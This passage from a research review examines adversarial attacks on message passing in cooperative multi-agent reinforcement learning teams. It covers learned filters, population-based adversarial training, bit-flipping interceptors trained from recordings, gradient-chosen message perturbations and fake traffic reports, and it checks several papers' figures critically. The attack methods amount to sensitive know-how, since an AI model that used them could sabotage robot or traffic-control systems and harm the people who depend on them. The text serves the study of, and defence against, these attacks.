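Against the fixed attack, the filter worked well. The CommNet team's return climbed back towards its original level, and the NDQ teams won about 60% of battles on the Baneling map and 55% on the scout map. Both stages contributed. Performance was poor when a random message generator replaced the reconstructor, and also when the filter repaired the message of a randomly chosen agent instead of the one the detector flagged. (The first comparison is a harsh one. Simply dropping the flagged message would have been a fairer alternative to repairing it.)

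The reconstructor can restore a message from the false version alone because the attack adds $\delta$ to the genuine message. A fixed attacker adds similar vectors in similar situations, so the reconstructor can learn to subtract them. If an attacker instead sent something unrelated to the genuine message, the reconstructor could at best guess a typical message.

The detector also judges each message by itself, without regard to what the receiver can see. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, let the receiver use its own observation and memory. They argue that removing bad messages outright is unworkable, because a useful message tells the receiver something it does not know, so it can seldom be sure whether to believe it. Their agents reduce a doubtful message's influence instead. Each agent scores its possible actions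 as

$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, f_M(o_i, m_j),$$

where $f_B$ gives scores based on the agent's own memory $h_i$, $f_M$ gives the scores that message $m_j$ suggests in light of the observation $o_i$, and $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of the message. An agent that hears the target is at a spot it has already searched can give that message a low weight.

This helps when the receiver has some evidence of its own, but the fighters on the scout map have none about where the enemies are. Yu and colleagues also train the reliability estimate on random messages and on messages computed from gradients, so the training does not prepare it for an attacker that has learned to evade it.

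### Retraining the attack against the filter

Xue and colleagues call a single filter brittle. Their filter had good results against an attacker that had stopped learning, but when they froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the CommNet team's return fell by about 30% in the version without penalties and about 20% in the version with them. The retrained attacker also significantly reduced the NDQ team's win rate.

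Comparing these losses with the original 40% and 33% does not show that the filter still blocked part of the attack, because the original attack stopped at a preset return and might have gone much further. The losses do show that an attacker with access to the defended team can undo most of the filter's apparent success, because the filter learned to recognise one attacker's behaviour, which the attacker then changed. Unlike with Mitchell and colleagues' filter, a false message can pass this one without agreeing with what the neighbours report.

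Xue and colleagues respond by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the defender's payoff is the team's return and the attacker's is its negative. The defender looks for the filter $\zeta$ that does best against the worst attack $\xi$:

$$\max_{\zeta} \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi, \zeta\Big].$$

R-MACRL approximates this in rounds. It keeps a set of attackers and a set of filters, plays every attacker against every filter, and records the team's average return for each pair in a table. It uses the table to compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of probability mixtures from which neither side would gain by switching to another policy in its set. It then trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers, adds both to the sets, and repeats. The process has converged when training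 produces no new policies. The defender ends up with several filters and a probability for using each, so an attacker cannot study just one filter.

The gains over a single filter are consistent but modest:

| Team and task | Return with single filter | Return with R-MACRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 2% |
| CommNet, penalty | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 11% |
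| TarMAC, easy | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 | 4% |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 | 5% |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 9% |
| NDQ, scout and two fighters | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 8% |

These returns may understate the damage an attacker could do. Both CommNet teams score higher under attack here than the 38 and 30 implied earlier for the intact teams, so either the teams differ between the two experiments or these attackers are weak. Xue and colleagues also do not report the test that broke the single filter, in which a new attacker trains against the finished defence with no limit on training time.

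The runs with two attackers raise the same doubt. On StarCraft maps with one extra unit, two of the team's four units were malicious. They learned to do damage in fewer steps than a single attacker, and the filter took many more steps to recover. R-MACRL scored 15.86 on the Baneling map and 18.39 on the scout map, compared with 15.50 and 17.03 for a single filter. But on the original tasks, two attackers often did less harm than one. The CommNet team with a single filter and no penalty scored 41.25 with two of its three predators malicious, compared with 40.74 with one. On the easy TarMAC task, the score rose from −4.24 with one attacker to −0.80 with two. Two attackers playing as well as possible could always do at least as much harm as one, because the second could just send its genuine messages. So either the scores are on different scales or the attackers had not found their best attacks.

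### A different attack on every channel

Xue and colleagues assume, for the sake of stealth, that the two attackers in these runs do not coordinate. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its method, MA3C, attacks every message in the team at once and can alter each differently, even when two come from the same sender.

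A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ message channels. A StarCraft map with a scout and ten Banelings has 110, which is hard for one attacker to learn to handle. MA3C splits the work among $N$ virtual attackers, one per sender. Each attacker receives its sender's observations and alters the $N-1$ messages that sender transmits. The attackers learn to lower the team's reward together through a shared critic, which takes the full state and all the alterations as input. On the two tasks where Yuan and colleagues compared them, these cooperating attackers did more damage than a single learner controlling all the channels, and both did much more than random noise.

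This attacker is far stronger than one compromised teammate. It represents an adversary that controls the entire network and knows every agent's observations, but can only make changes up to a fixed size. It is mainly used as an opponent for training the team.

The second part of MA3C is a population of such attackers. A team that trains against one opponent tends to learn that opponent's habits, as the filter did. For single agents, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) had proposed drawing a random adversary from a group at the start of each episode, so that an agent that adapts too closely to one is vulnerable to another. Yuan and colleagues add a rule to keep the group varied. They record how the team behaves under each attacker and compress each record into a vector. A newly trained attacker replaces the oldest member of the group if its vector is far enough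 from all the others. If it is too close to an existing attacker, only the more damaging of the two stays. The team and the population, which has 20 attackers by default, take turns training.

On the scout map, the population contained attackers that won in different ways. One made a fighter wander off and leave the other to face the enemies alone. Another sent both fighters to the wrong place by giving them a false enemy position. A third got the fighters to hold their fire during the battle. Researchers who train only one attacker would typically find one of these attacks and could easily conclude that defending against it solves the whole problem.

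Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of training a team against 20 new attackers. Besides StarCraft, they used Hallway, where agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment, and Gold Panner, where one agent can see the gold and all three must gather to load it. The agents broadcast their observations. The table gives success rates:

| Training | Hallway, 2 corridors | Hallway, 3 corridors | Scout, 2 fighters | Scout, 10 Banelings | Gold Panner, 4 regions | Gold Panner, 9 regions |
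|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Against random noise | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Against one evolving attacker | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Against a population, no variety rule | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MA3C | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

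The benefit of training against a population of attackers is clearest on the map with the scout and two fighters. Training there against one evolving attacker, even with its earlier versions kept in a pool, left the team about as vulnerable as ordinary training did (win rates of 0.28 and 0.26), while MA3C raised the win rate to 0.67. In Gold Panner, however, training against one attacker matched MA3C, and training against a population without the variety rule did worse than either. So more attackers do not help if they are too alike. The Hallway scores are weaker evidence because they vary a lot between runs.

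Hallway also shows that a small change to a message may be enough. Each message is a single number, and in the three-corridor version, attackers who could shift it by at most 1 cut the ordinary team's success rate from 100% to zero. Random noise within the same limit left the success rate at 53%.

The test favours MA3C somewhat, because the 20 new attackers came from MA3C's own training procedure. The scores are averages over attackers saved at different stages of training, including early ones, so the strongest attacker would do more harm than the table shows. Training also took much longer with MA3C, at about five days in Gold Panner with four regions, compared with nine hours for ordinary training.

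Sun and colleagues object that learned defences like Xue and colleagues' filter have no guarantee, especially against adaptive attackers. Their alternative, the Ablated Message Ensemble, trains an agent to act on random subsets of its messages, then takes a majority vote over the actions it chooses from different subsets. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the messages a victim receives, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker sends. In a team of three, each agent receives only two messages, so a single false sender controls half of them and the guarantee no longer holds. It therefore does not cover the three predators or either of the three-unit StarCraft maps.

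Voting also relies on overlap between honest messages. In Gold Panner, where only one agent sees the gold, the voting team, even without an attack, succeeded in 23% of episodes with four regions and in none with nine. Voting is better suited to attacks on only some of the channels, but in that setting it won 60% of battles on the map with the scout and two fighters, compared with 81% for MA3C.

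## An interceptor that flips message bits without knowing the team's reward

The attackers in the previous section learned by playing many episodes with their victims and watching the reward fall, which the operators of a real team would probably notice. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that needs neither practice with the victims nor access to their reward. The attacker is a man-in-the-middle that has no access to the agents' networks. It uses only recordings of the agents' observations, messages and actions to learn which bits of their 16-bit messages to flip.

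### Learning the attack from recordings

For each agent $j$, the attacker uses supervised learning on the recorded actions to train a surrogate model $\hat\pi_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$, which predicts the agent's action $a_j$ from its observation $o_j$ and incoming messages $m_j$. Wu and colleagues also train the surrogates on copies of the recorded inputs with slight random noise added, because the attacker will later rely on how a surrogate's output changes when a message changes. A surrogate can predict every recorded action correctly and still get those changes wrong.

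The attacker still needs some measure of damage, and it gets one from the team's habits. A well-trained team usually does what earns reward, so the attacker treats common actions as good ones and rewards itself when the agents do something they would rarely do:

$$R_{adv} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j).$$

Suppose a surrogate gives a predator an 80% chance of heading towards the prey and a 2% chance of heading away. That predator's term is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.2$ if it heads towards the prey and $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ if it heads away. The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. A common model in that field assumes that the probability of a behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the logarithm of the probability equals the reward up to a constant.

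Rare actions aren't always harmful, though, since an agent may have a second route that is just as good. The measure also ignores how bad the agent's situation is. A predator that a false message has lured to the far side of the field counts as behaving normally while it walks back.

A critic network then learns to estimate the attacker's total future reward from all the agents' observations and actions. The recordings contain mostly normal behaviour, so the critic's estimates for abnormal actions are largely extrapolation.

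Finally, the attacker trains the policy that chooses the flips. This network takes in every agent's observation and message and outputs one number $\delta$ per bit, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "leave alone". The altered message is

$$m^{adv} = \delta(1-m) + (1-\delta)m.$$

For the four-bit message 1011, flipping the two middle bits works like this:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
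| $m$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\delta$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\delta(1-m)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1-\delta)m$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $m^{adv}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A computer would normally flip a bit with the logical operation XOR, which has no gradient. The arithmetic version also accepts values of $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so the attacker can calculate how a slightly stronger tendency to flip a bit would change the surrogates' actions, and how those actions would change the critic's estimate. Training increases that estimate minus a penalty for each flip.

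The penalty is zero for the first 3,000 of about 50,000 training episodes and then grows steadily. The attacker flips bits freely at first and gradually learns to attack with fewer flips. Policies saved during training differ in how many bits they flip, and Wu and colleagues compare each with flipping the same number of bits at random.

### Chosen flips against random flips

In all three test tasks, the agents try to reach a target, and each contact with it, called a "collision", counts as a success.

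- In **predator-capture-prey**, three predators see everything, while two capture agents cannot see any other agent. Each capture agent receives 16 bits from each predator, 48 in all.
- In **partially observable predator-prey**, four predators hunt together. Each sees the prey only when it is close, and can tell the others where it is.
- In **speaker-listener**, one agent knows which of three coloured goals is the right one, and the other has to go there.

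Chosen flips did more damage than random ones in every task and at every number of flips, although the gap narrowed with fewer flips. The contrast was clearest in partially observable predator-prey, where random flips did almost nothing regardless of how many bits they changed. Wu and colleagues explain that these predators also act on their own observations, and that irregular errors do not steer them in any consistent direction. Chosen flips still hurt the predators, which ignored prey they could see when under attack. An agent's own sensors can therefore make it tolerant of noise without making it safe from an attacker, and testing a team only with random errors would miss this vulnerability.

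Wu and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that writes a whole new message instead of choosing which bits to flip. The table compares the two by collisions prevented per flipped bit. The last column shows results for a white-box version of the flipping attack that learned from the agents' real networks and reward.

| Task | Bits changed: flipping | Bits changed: rewriting | Damage per flip: flipping | Rewriting | Random | White-box |
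|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | 7.5% | 38.7% | 4.58 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.60 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | 28.3% | 65% | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Speaker-listener | about 8% | about 8% | 31.38 | 30.72 | 13.68 | 41.56 |

In predator-capture-prey, 7.5% of 48 bits is fewer than four. Multiplying the damage per flip by the share of bits changed suggests that the rewriting version prevented about 20% to 30% more collisions in total in the two hunting tasks. So flipping's advantage seems to be that it leaves more of the message intact, which should make the attack harder to notice.

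With surrogates and an inferred reward, the attacker did almost as much damage as the white-box version in the hunting tasks and about a quarter less in speaker-listener. The white-box version replaced both the surrogates and the inferred reward, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference. These tasks also suit an attacker that learns from the agents' habits, because the right action is nearly always to head for the target. A task with several equally good routes would be a harder test.

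### The robot runs and the two headline figures

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Robotarium, a testbed that researchers can use remotely. Small wheeled robots drive in an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres while an overhead camera tracks them. Real collisions aren't allowed, so the researchers recorded the robots' paths and checked afterwards when circles drawn around two robots would have overlapped. They ran three episodes in each of the two conditions and flipped the same number of bits in both.

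| Task | Reward, chosen flips | Reward, random flips | Collisions, chosen flips | Collisions, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | −0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The middle row is the average of the four robots' individual scores. Wu and colleagues' printed average for the attack in that task repeats the predator-capture-prey figures and doesn't match the individual scores, so it looks like a copying error.

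Chosen flips nearly eliminated contact with the target, while robots under random flips still reached it fairly often. But three episodes are very few, and the reported standard deviations do not help much. Those for collisions are about what a yes-or-no count at each time step would give, so they seem to describe variation between time steps, not between runs. The runs show that chosen flips were more effective than random ones on real robots, but not how much either attack reduced the team's performance, because there is no score for robots without an attack or for robots without messages.

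The paper's headline percentages have the same problem. According to the introduction, the attack reduced reward by 465% in simulation and by 201% on the robots. The abstract gives only the 201% and mentions the robots separately, so a reader would take the figure for a simulation result.

These rewards can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%. In predator-capture-prey on the robots, reward fell from −0.18 under random flips to −0.71 under chosen flips, a drop of 0.53, or 294% of 0.18. In speaker-listener, the drop from −0.21 to −0.43 is 105%. The average of the two is 200%, which matches 201% allowing for rounding. The 201% is therefore almost certainly the robot figure, as stated in the introduction, but it seems to cover only two of the three tasks mentioned there. For the third task, the same calculation gives a drop of 3,800% because the random-flip score is so close to zero.

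The 465% figure can't be checked in the same way from the published tables. Both percentages compare the attack with random flipping, not with an undisturbed team, and both depend heavily on how close the comparison score is to zero. The absolute differences in the table, between 0.22 and 0.76, are a better guide to the attack's effect.

### What the attacker has to see

The attacker never reads the agents' networks, but it must see all their observations, both while making the recordings and at every step of the attack. The policy that chooses the flips takes all these observations as input. Xue and colleagues' attacker sees only one corrupted agent's history but needs the reward and a lot of practice, so neither attack is more realistic in every respect.

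Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather the observations by shadowing the robots, or get its data through malware or an insecure network. Shadowing might work in an arena like the Robotarium, where one overhead camera shows every robot's position. If the robots have their own cameras or laser scanners, an outsider would have to reconstruct each robot's view, and the experiments do not test how errors in that reconstruction affect the attack. Malware would get the real observations, but it could probably also copy the robot's neural network, which would make learning from recordings mostly unnecessary.

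The recordings also have to be long. The surrogates' error levelled off before 5,000 episodes, or up to half a million steps at 100 steps per episode, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a team might detect someone collecting so much data. Old recordings do stay useful for a while, though. After the researchers trained the team for another 10,000 episodes, the unchanged attack was only slightly less effective.

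Wu and colleagues mention defending with a parity bit, which records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. It detects an attack only if an odd number of bits are flipped. In the four-bit example above, the message has three ones both before and after the attack, so it would pass the check. An interceptor could also flip the parity bit. Authentication with a secret key would stop the attack, unless the attacker has broken into the senders. Sun and colleagues' voting defence would not help much, because this attacker can alter every message a victim receives.

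### Later attacks that need less

Later message attacks on reinforcement-learning teams have mostly assumed an attacker with more access. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Parada and Angeloudis) attacks teams of simulated cars that share learned messages within 60 metres, and computes the perturbations from the cars' own networks. Standen and colleagues also assume full white-box access. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to blocking channels, but trains it on the team's reward. Other work, such as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Li, 2023), studies attackers with partial knowledge.

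Attackers with less access have succeeded on closely related problems. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) perturb the agents' observations instead of their messages. Their attacker sees the agents' observations but not their actions, so it can't train a surrogate. Instead, it trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others' and then looks for small perturbations that make the predictions fail. The agents' observations then conflict, so two hunters, for instance, may chase the same prey in different places.

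The other attack, Hadamard, adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation without reading anything. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so one agent might get $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ and another $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon, +\epsilon, -\epsilon)$.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the attacks matched or beat an attack that used surrogates. In StarCraft, the attack based on predictions came close to a white-box attack in two of six battles, while the fixed patterns often did little better than random noise. As few as 1,000 recorded steps could be enough to train the prediction network, and in the worst case the attack made food-gathering episodes almost four times as long.

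If agents send each other their raw observations, an interceptor could try the same trick on the messages. It would probably do less damage, because each receiver would still have its own accurate view. It would also be easy to spot with a filter like Mitchell and colleagues', which looks for reports that are inconsistent with each other.

A "black-box" attacker can still have a lot of access. The attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also perturbs observations and uses surrogates in place of the victims' networks. During training, however, the attacker sees the full state and the team's reward, and can override the actions of the agent it is attacking.

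*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) studies another attacker with little information. The target is a single traffic-light controller trained by reinforcement learning, with no team and no learned code. It controls a simulated junction in Cologne and relies on reported queue lengths. The attacker sees only the traffic on its own approach road and the current light phase, and it can add imaginary cars to its own road's report. Authentication would not stop the attack, because the attacker files the report itself.

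The attacker trains a surrogate on this partial view. The surrogate predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the full reports, but the resulting attacks did similar damage. Average waiting times across eight simulated runs were:

| Attack | Up to 10 false cars per lane | Up to 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, own road only | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
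| Surrogate, full reports | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Random additions | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. Always reporting the maximum did at least as much damage as using the surrogate, and it required no knowledge of the controller. Most of the extra delay fell on the other roads, because the controller gave the attacker's road more green time. Even under attack, the controller did better than a fixed timetable, which had an average wait of 38.9 seconds.

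The simple rule works because everyone knows what a queue length means, and a longer queue gets more green time. The traffic operators could at least reject a queue that grows faster than cars can arrive. A learned 16-bit code doesn't allow this kind of check, but an outsider can't tell from the code which flips will matter, so an attacker needs recordings to find out.

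## Choosing which message to alter, for which agent and when

An attacker that knows the victims' networks can compute which parts of a message matter, without needing recordings. Standen and colleagues use this knowledge to decide which messages to alter, for which agent, and when. At each step, their attacker picks at most one victim and alters some of its incoming messages. It tries to alter few messages, at few steps and by small amounts, because each restriction makes the attack harder to notice.

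The idea of choosing when to attack comes from attacks on single agents. In five Atari games, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reduced the agent's reward as much by attacking at selected steps as by attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduced the number of attacked steps to one or two.

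An attacker facing a team of agents also has to choose which one to attack. Chen and colleagues trained an attacker to pick both an agent and a harmful action at each step, recent work that Standen and colleagues overlook when they say that nobody had addressed this choice before. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a group of agents to attack by repeatedly adding the one that would reduce the team's reward the most. Neither attack works through messages, though.

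### Changing an action without doing harm

Standen and colleagues separate attack *success*, which means that the victim's action changed, from attack *impact*, which is how much the change hurts the team. Suppose an agent on its way to a goal has these Q-values (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Q-value | Cost compared with the best action | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |
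| Right | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| Stay | 3.0 | 2.0 | 32.8% |
| Left | 1.0 | 4.0 | 65.6% |

An attacker that only aims to change the agent's action will probably make it choose "right", because a tiny shift in the estimates is enough. The attack then counts as a success, but the team loses only 0.1. The team would lose 4.0 if the agent chose "left", but the false message would have to distort the estimates much more.

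The three objectives handle this trade-off differently. Let $p(a) = e^{Q(a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(b)}$ turn the Q-values into probabilities, and let $c(a)$ be the cost in the third column. The attacker tries to increase one of

$$L_{plain} = -\log p(a_{best}), \qquad L_{worst} = \log p(a_{worst}), \qquad L_{weighted} = \sum_a \frac{c(a)}{\sum_b c(b)} \log p(a).$$

The plain objective makes the usual action less likely and ignores what replaces it. The worst-action objective pushes towards "left". The weighted objective pushes towards every costly action in proportion to its cost, so here it puts about two thirds of its weight on "left", a third on "stay" and almost none on "right". (The printed formula for the worst-action objective has the action's cost where its Q-value should be. The version above follows the description in the text.)

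To choose its targets, the attacker computes how fast the objective changes with each number in each message. The score for the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ is the sum of the sizes of these gradients:

$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|.$$

The attacker selects the highest-scoring messages for each agent, picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total score, and attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold. It then computes the false messages with projected gradient descent, using 20 steps of size 0.1. None of this requires training, but the attacker must know what every possible victim currently observes.

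### Eighteen collisions or almost none

Standen and colleagues tested the attack on a navigation game, two versions of Predator-Prey and two of Traffic Junction. They limited each change to an L2 (straight-line) distance of 1 and compared attacks on about 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. For the baseline attacks, they took timing rules from single-agent work and used them to pick the victim as well. The messages in these baselines were chosen at random, and the objective was the plain one.

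The largest effect was in the big Traffic Junction, where up to 20 cars share their observations. Without an attack, these cars had 0.14 collisions per episode.

| Attack | Victim's action changed | Collisions, 25% of steps | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-action objective, targets chosen by gradient | 99% | 11.94 | 18.03 | 14.06 |
| Weighted objective, targets chosen by gradient | 99% | 13.55 | 17.29 | 15.29 |
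| Baseline: largest gap between best and worst Q-value | 96% | 8.08 | 15.23 | 22.0 |
| Baseline: highest ratio of best to worst Q-value | 100% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The ratio baseline changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no collisions. It made cars brake or drive at moments when either choice was safe.

Standen and colleagues also swapped the parts of their attack one at a time. In the big junction at the middle rate, changing the objective affected the team's score much more than changing how messages were chosen. With randomly chosen messages, the team scored −31.0 under the plain objective and −219.6 under the weighted one, compared with −28.2 without an attack. Ranking the messages instead of choosing them at random, with the weighted objective, did slightly less damage, giving a score of −210.6.

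Why should the objective matter so much here? A car has only two actions, so making one less likely is the same as making the other more likely. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two Q-values and $p$ is the probability of the preferred action, then

$$\nabla L_{plain} = -(1-p)\,\nabla\Delta, \qquad \nabla L_{worst} = -p\,\nabla\Delta.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, so projected gradient descent with normalised steps should produce the same false message from either. But they differ in size, which the attacker uses to decide whom to attack and when. The next table compares two cars, using invented Q-values and assuming that their messages influence $\Delta$ equally.

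| Selection rule | Car A: brake −3.0, drive −3.1 | Car B: brake −1.0, drive −11.0 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the plain objective | 0.475 | 0.00005 | A |
| Gradient of the worst-action objective | 0.525 | 1.000 | B |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.1 | 10 | B |
| Ratio, $\max Q / (1 + \min Q)$ | 1.43 | 0.10 | A |

Only car B will crash if it makes the wrong choice. The plain objective leads the attacker to car A, which is nearly indifferent between its actions, and with 20 cars on the road there is probably always a car like that. The large difference between −31.0 and −219.6 therefore seems to come from better choices of victim and moment rather than from better false messages. The gap baseline's results support this. It used the plain objective and random messages but attacked when a lot was at stake, and at the highest attack rate it did more damage than any other attack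 in the table.

The calculation also explains why the ratio baseline did so little damage. Every reward in Traffic Junction is negative or zero, and when Q-values are negative, the ratio tends to be highest when the two values are close together and the choice of action matters little. Another baseline, which measures how skewed the Q-values are, gives every two-action state the same score, because the mean and median of two numbers are always equal. Beating these two baselines in Traffic Junction is therefore weak evidence that an attack is effective.

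With two actions, the weighted objective is also identical to the worst-action objective, because the preferred action has zero cost. Yet with random messages at the middle rate, the two scored −219.6 and −227.7. These should be the same attack, so the eight-point difference suggests that the nine points attributed to ranking could be noise.

Ranking could add little in the big junction, because attacks with random messages already changed the action at least 96% of the time. It helped more in the Predator-Prey version with diagonal moves, where attacks using the weighted objective at the highest rate lowered the score from 35.6 to 20.8 with random messages and to 17.1 with ranked ones. In the other version of Predator-Prey, the plain objective did slightly more damage than the other two, so aiming for harmful actions does not always make an attack stronger.

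Standen and colleagues report that their attack did best in 15 of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, with a mean improvement of 42% over the baselines in those 15. They also found that ranking messages did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 combinations.

### Attacks that seemed to help the team

Some teams scored higher under attack. In the navigation game with shared observations, the score rose from 1.56 to about 2.0 under five of the eight attacks at the lowest attack rate. Standen and colleagues suggest that these teams had learned slightly suboptimal policies, so a forced change sometimes helped. They acknowledge that this undermines one of their assumptions, because a Q-value is a good guide to how much an action will hurt the score only if the agent is well trained.

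The way the attack rate was controlled may be another cause. The thresholds were set using episodes without attacks, so the number of attacked steps depended on how each episode went. The episodes then appear to have been grouped by the resulting rate. If a team reaches its goal quickly and has few high-stakes moments afterwards, its episode falls in the low-rate group and makes that group's results look better.

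Two baselines in the navigation game show the pattern this would produce. The teams used RIAL's two-number code and scored 0.68 without an attack. Under the gap rule, which attacks when the choice of action matters most, the score fell from 1.36 at the lowest attack rate to −0.01 at the highest. Under another rule, which attacks when the best Q-value is high and things are therefore going well, the score rose with the attack rate, from 0.43 to 0.97.

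A more direct sign of the problem appears in the big junction, again with RIAL. At the highest rate, the ratio baseline changed almost none of its victims' actions, yet the cars averaged 0.67 collisions, compared with 0.16 without an attack. The false messages might have changed what the victims sent to other cars, but it is at least as likely that episodes with more collisions also had more steps above the threshold. Grouping could not produce the 18 collisions in the earlier table, however, because cars that normally collide once in seven episodes do not provide enough bad episodes.

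### Why the two-number code held up

RIAL's code was much harder to attack than shared observations in every task except navigation. The table gives scores without an attack and under the weighted attack at the highest rate.

| Task | Shared observations, no attack | Attacked | RIAL, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Predator-Prey | 42.4 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
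| Predator-Prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 32.9 |
| Traffic Junction, small | −1.33 | −18.09 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Traffic Junction, large | −28.2 | −190.4 | −25.8 | −27.1 |

The worst-action attack did somewhat more damage in diagonal Predator-Prey, where it cut the RIAL team's score to 29.7. The predators still caught about 4.1 prey per episode, as many as before. Given the reward formula, the loss must have come from failed attempts to catch prey, which rose from about 10 to about 22 per episode.

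Much of this resistance comes from the limit on the attacker, who can change a message by at most 1. RIAL's four symbols are the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the closest ones are 2 apart, so the attacker can move a message only halfway to another symbol. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could round each incoming message to the nearest valid symbol, which would remove small changes and force the attacker to replace whole messages.

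Replacing a message is not difficult, though. Wu and colleagues' interceptor does something similar when it flips bits, and with only four symbols, an attacker could try each one on a copy of the victim's network. The experiment shows that small changes to a widely spaced code do little damage, but it does not test the effect of swapping one valid symbol for another.

The messages that the RIAL agents received may also have had little effect on their actions. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. In simple matrix games, they trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. Such a team would appear to communicate,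 but altering its messages would not change how it acts.

Lowe and colleagues propose a measure of listening, the causal influence of communication. It tries every possible message on the receiver in the same situation and calculates the mutual information between message and action:

$$\sum_{a,m} p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}, \qquad p(a,m) = p(a \mid m)\,p(m).$$

If a car brakes after two of the four symbols and drives after the other two, and all four are equally likely, the mutual information between symbol and action is one bit. If the car brakes after every symbol, the mutual information is zero, and replacing the message cannot change its next action. Measuring this takes little compute with four symbols, and it would show whether an attack failed because the code was robust or because the car ignored the messages.

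Standen and colleagues do not report such a measure or a no-communication baseline. In the large junction, cars exchanging two numbers had clean scores about as good as those of cars sharing full observations, which could mean either that the code was efficient or that the task required little communication. The missing baseline matters less for the cars with shared observations. On Sukhbaatar and colleagues' version of the task, only about a fifth of episodes without communication had any collision, so 18 collisions per episode is almost certainly worse than the cars would do without messages.

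Two communication methods are also too few to show what makes a code robust. Shared observations and RIAL differ in length, the spacing of valid messages, how much information they give the receiver and whether the agents learned them. Standen and colleagues note that a change of 1 might distort an observation far more than it distorts a RIAL symbol, or less if the observation is long. Learning a code does not by itself protect a team, since Xue and colleagues seriously damaged CommNet's learned messages, although with much larger changes. Testing CommNet under the same limit of 1 would help separate the effect of learning from that of spacing.

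### Attacks that do not choose their moment

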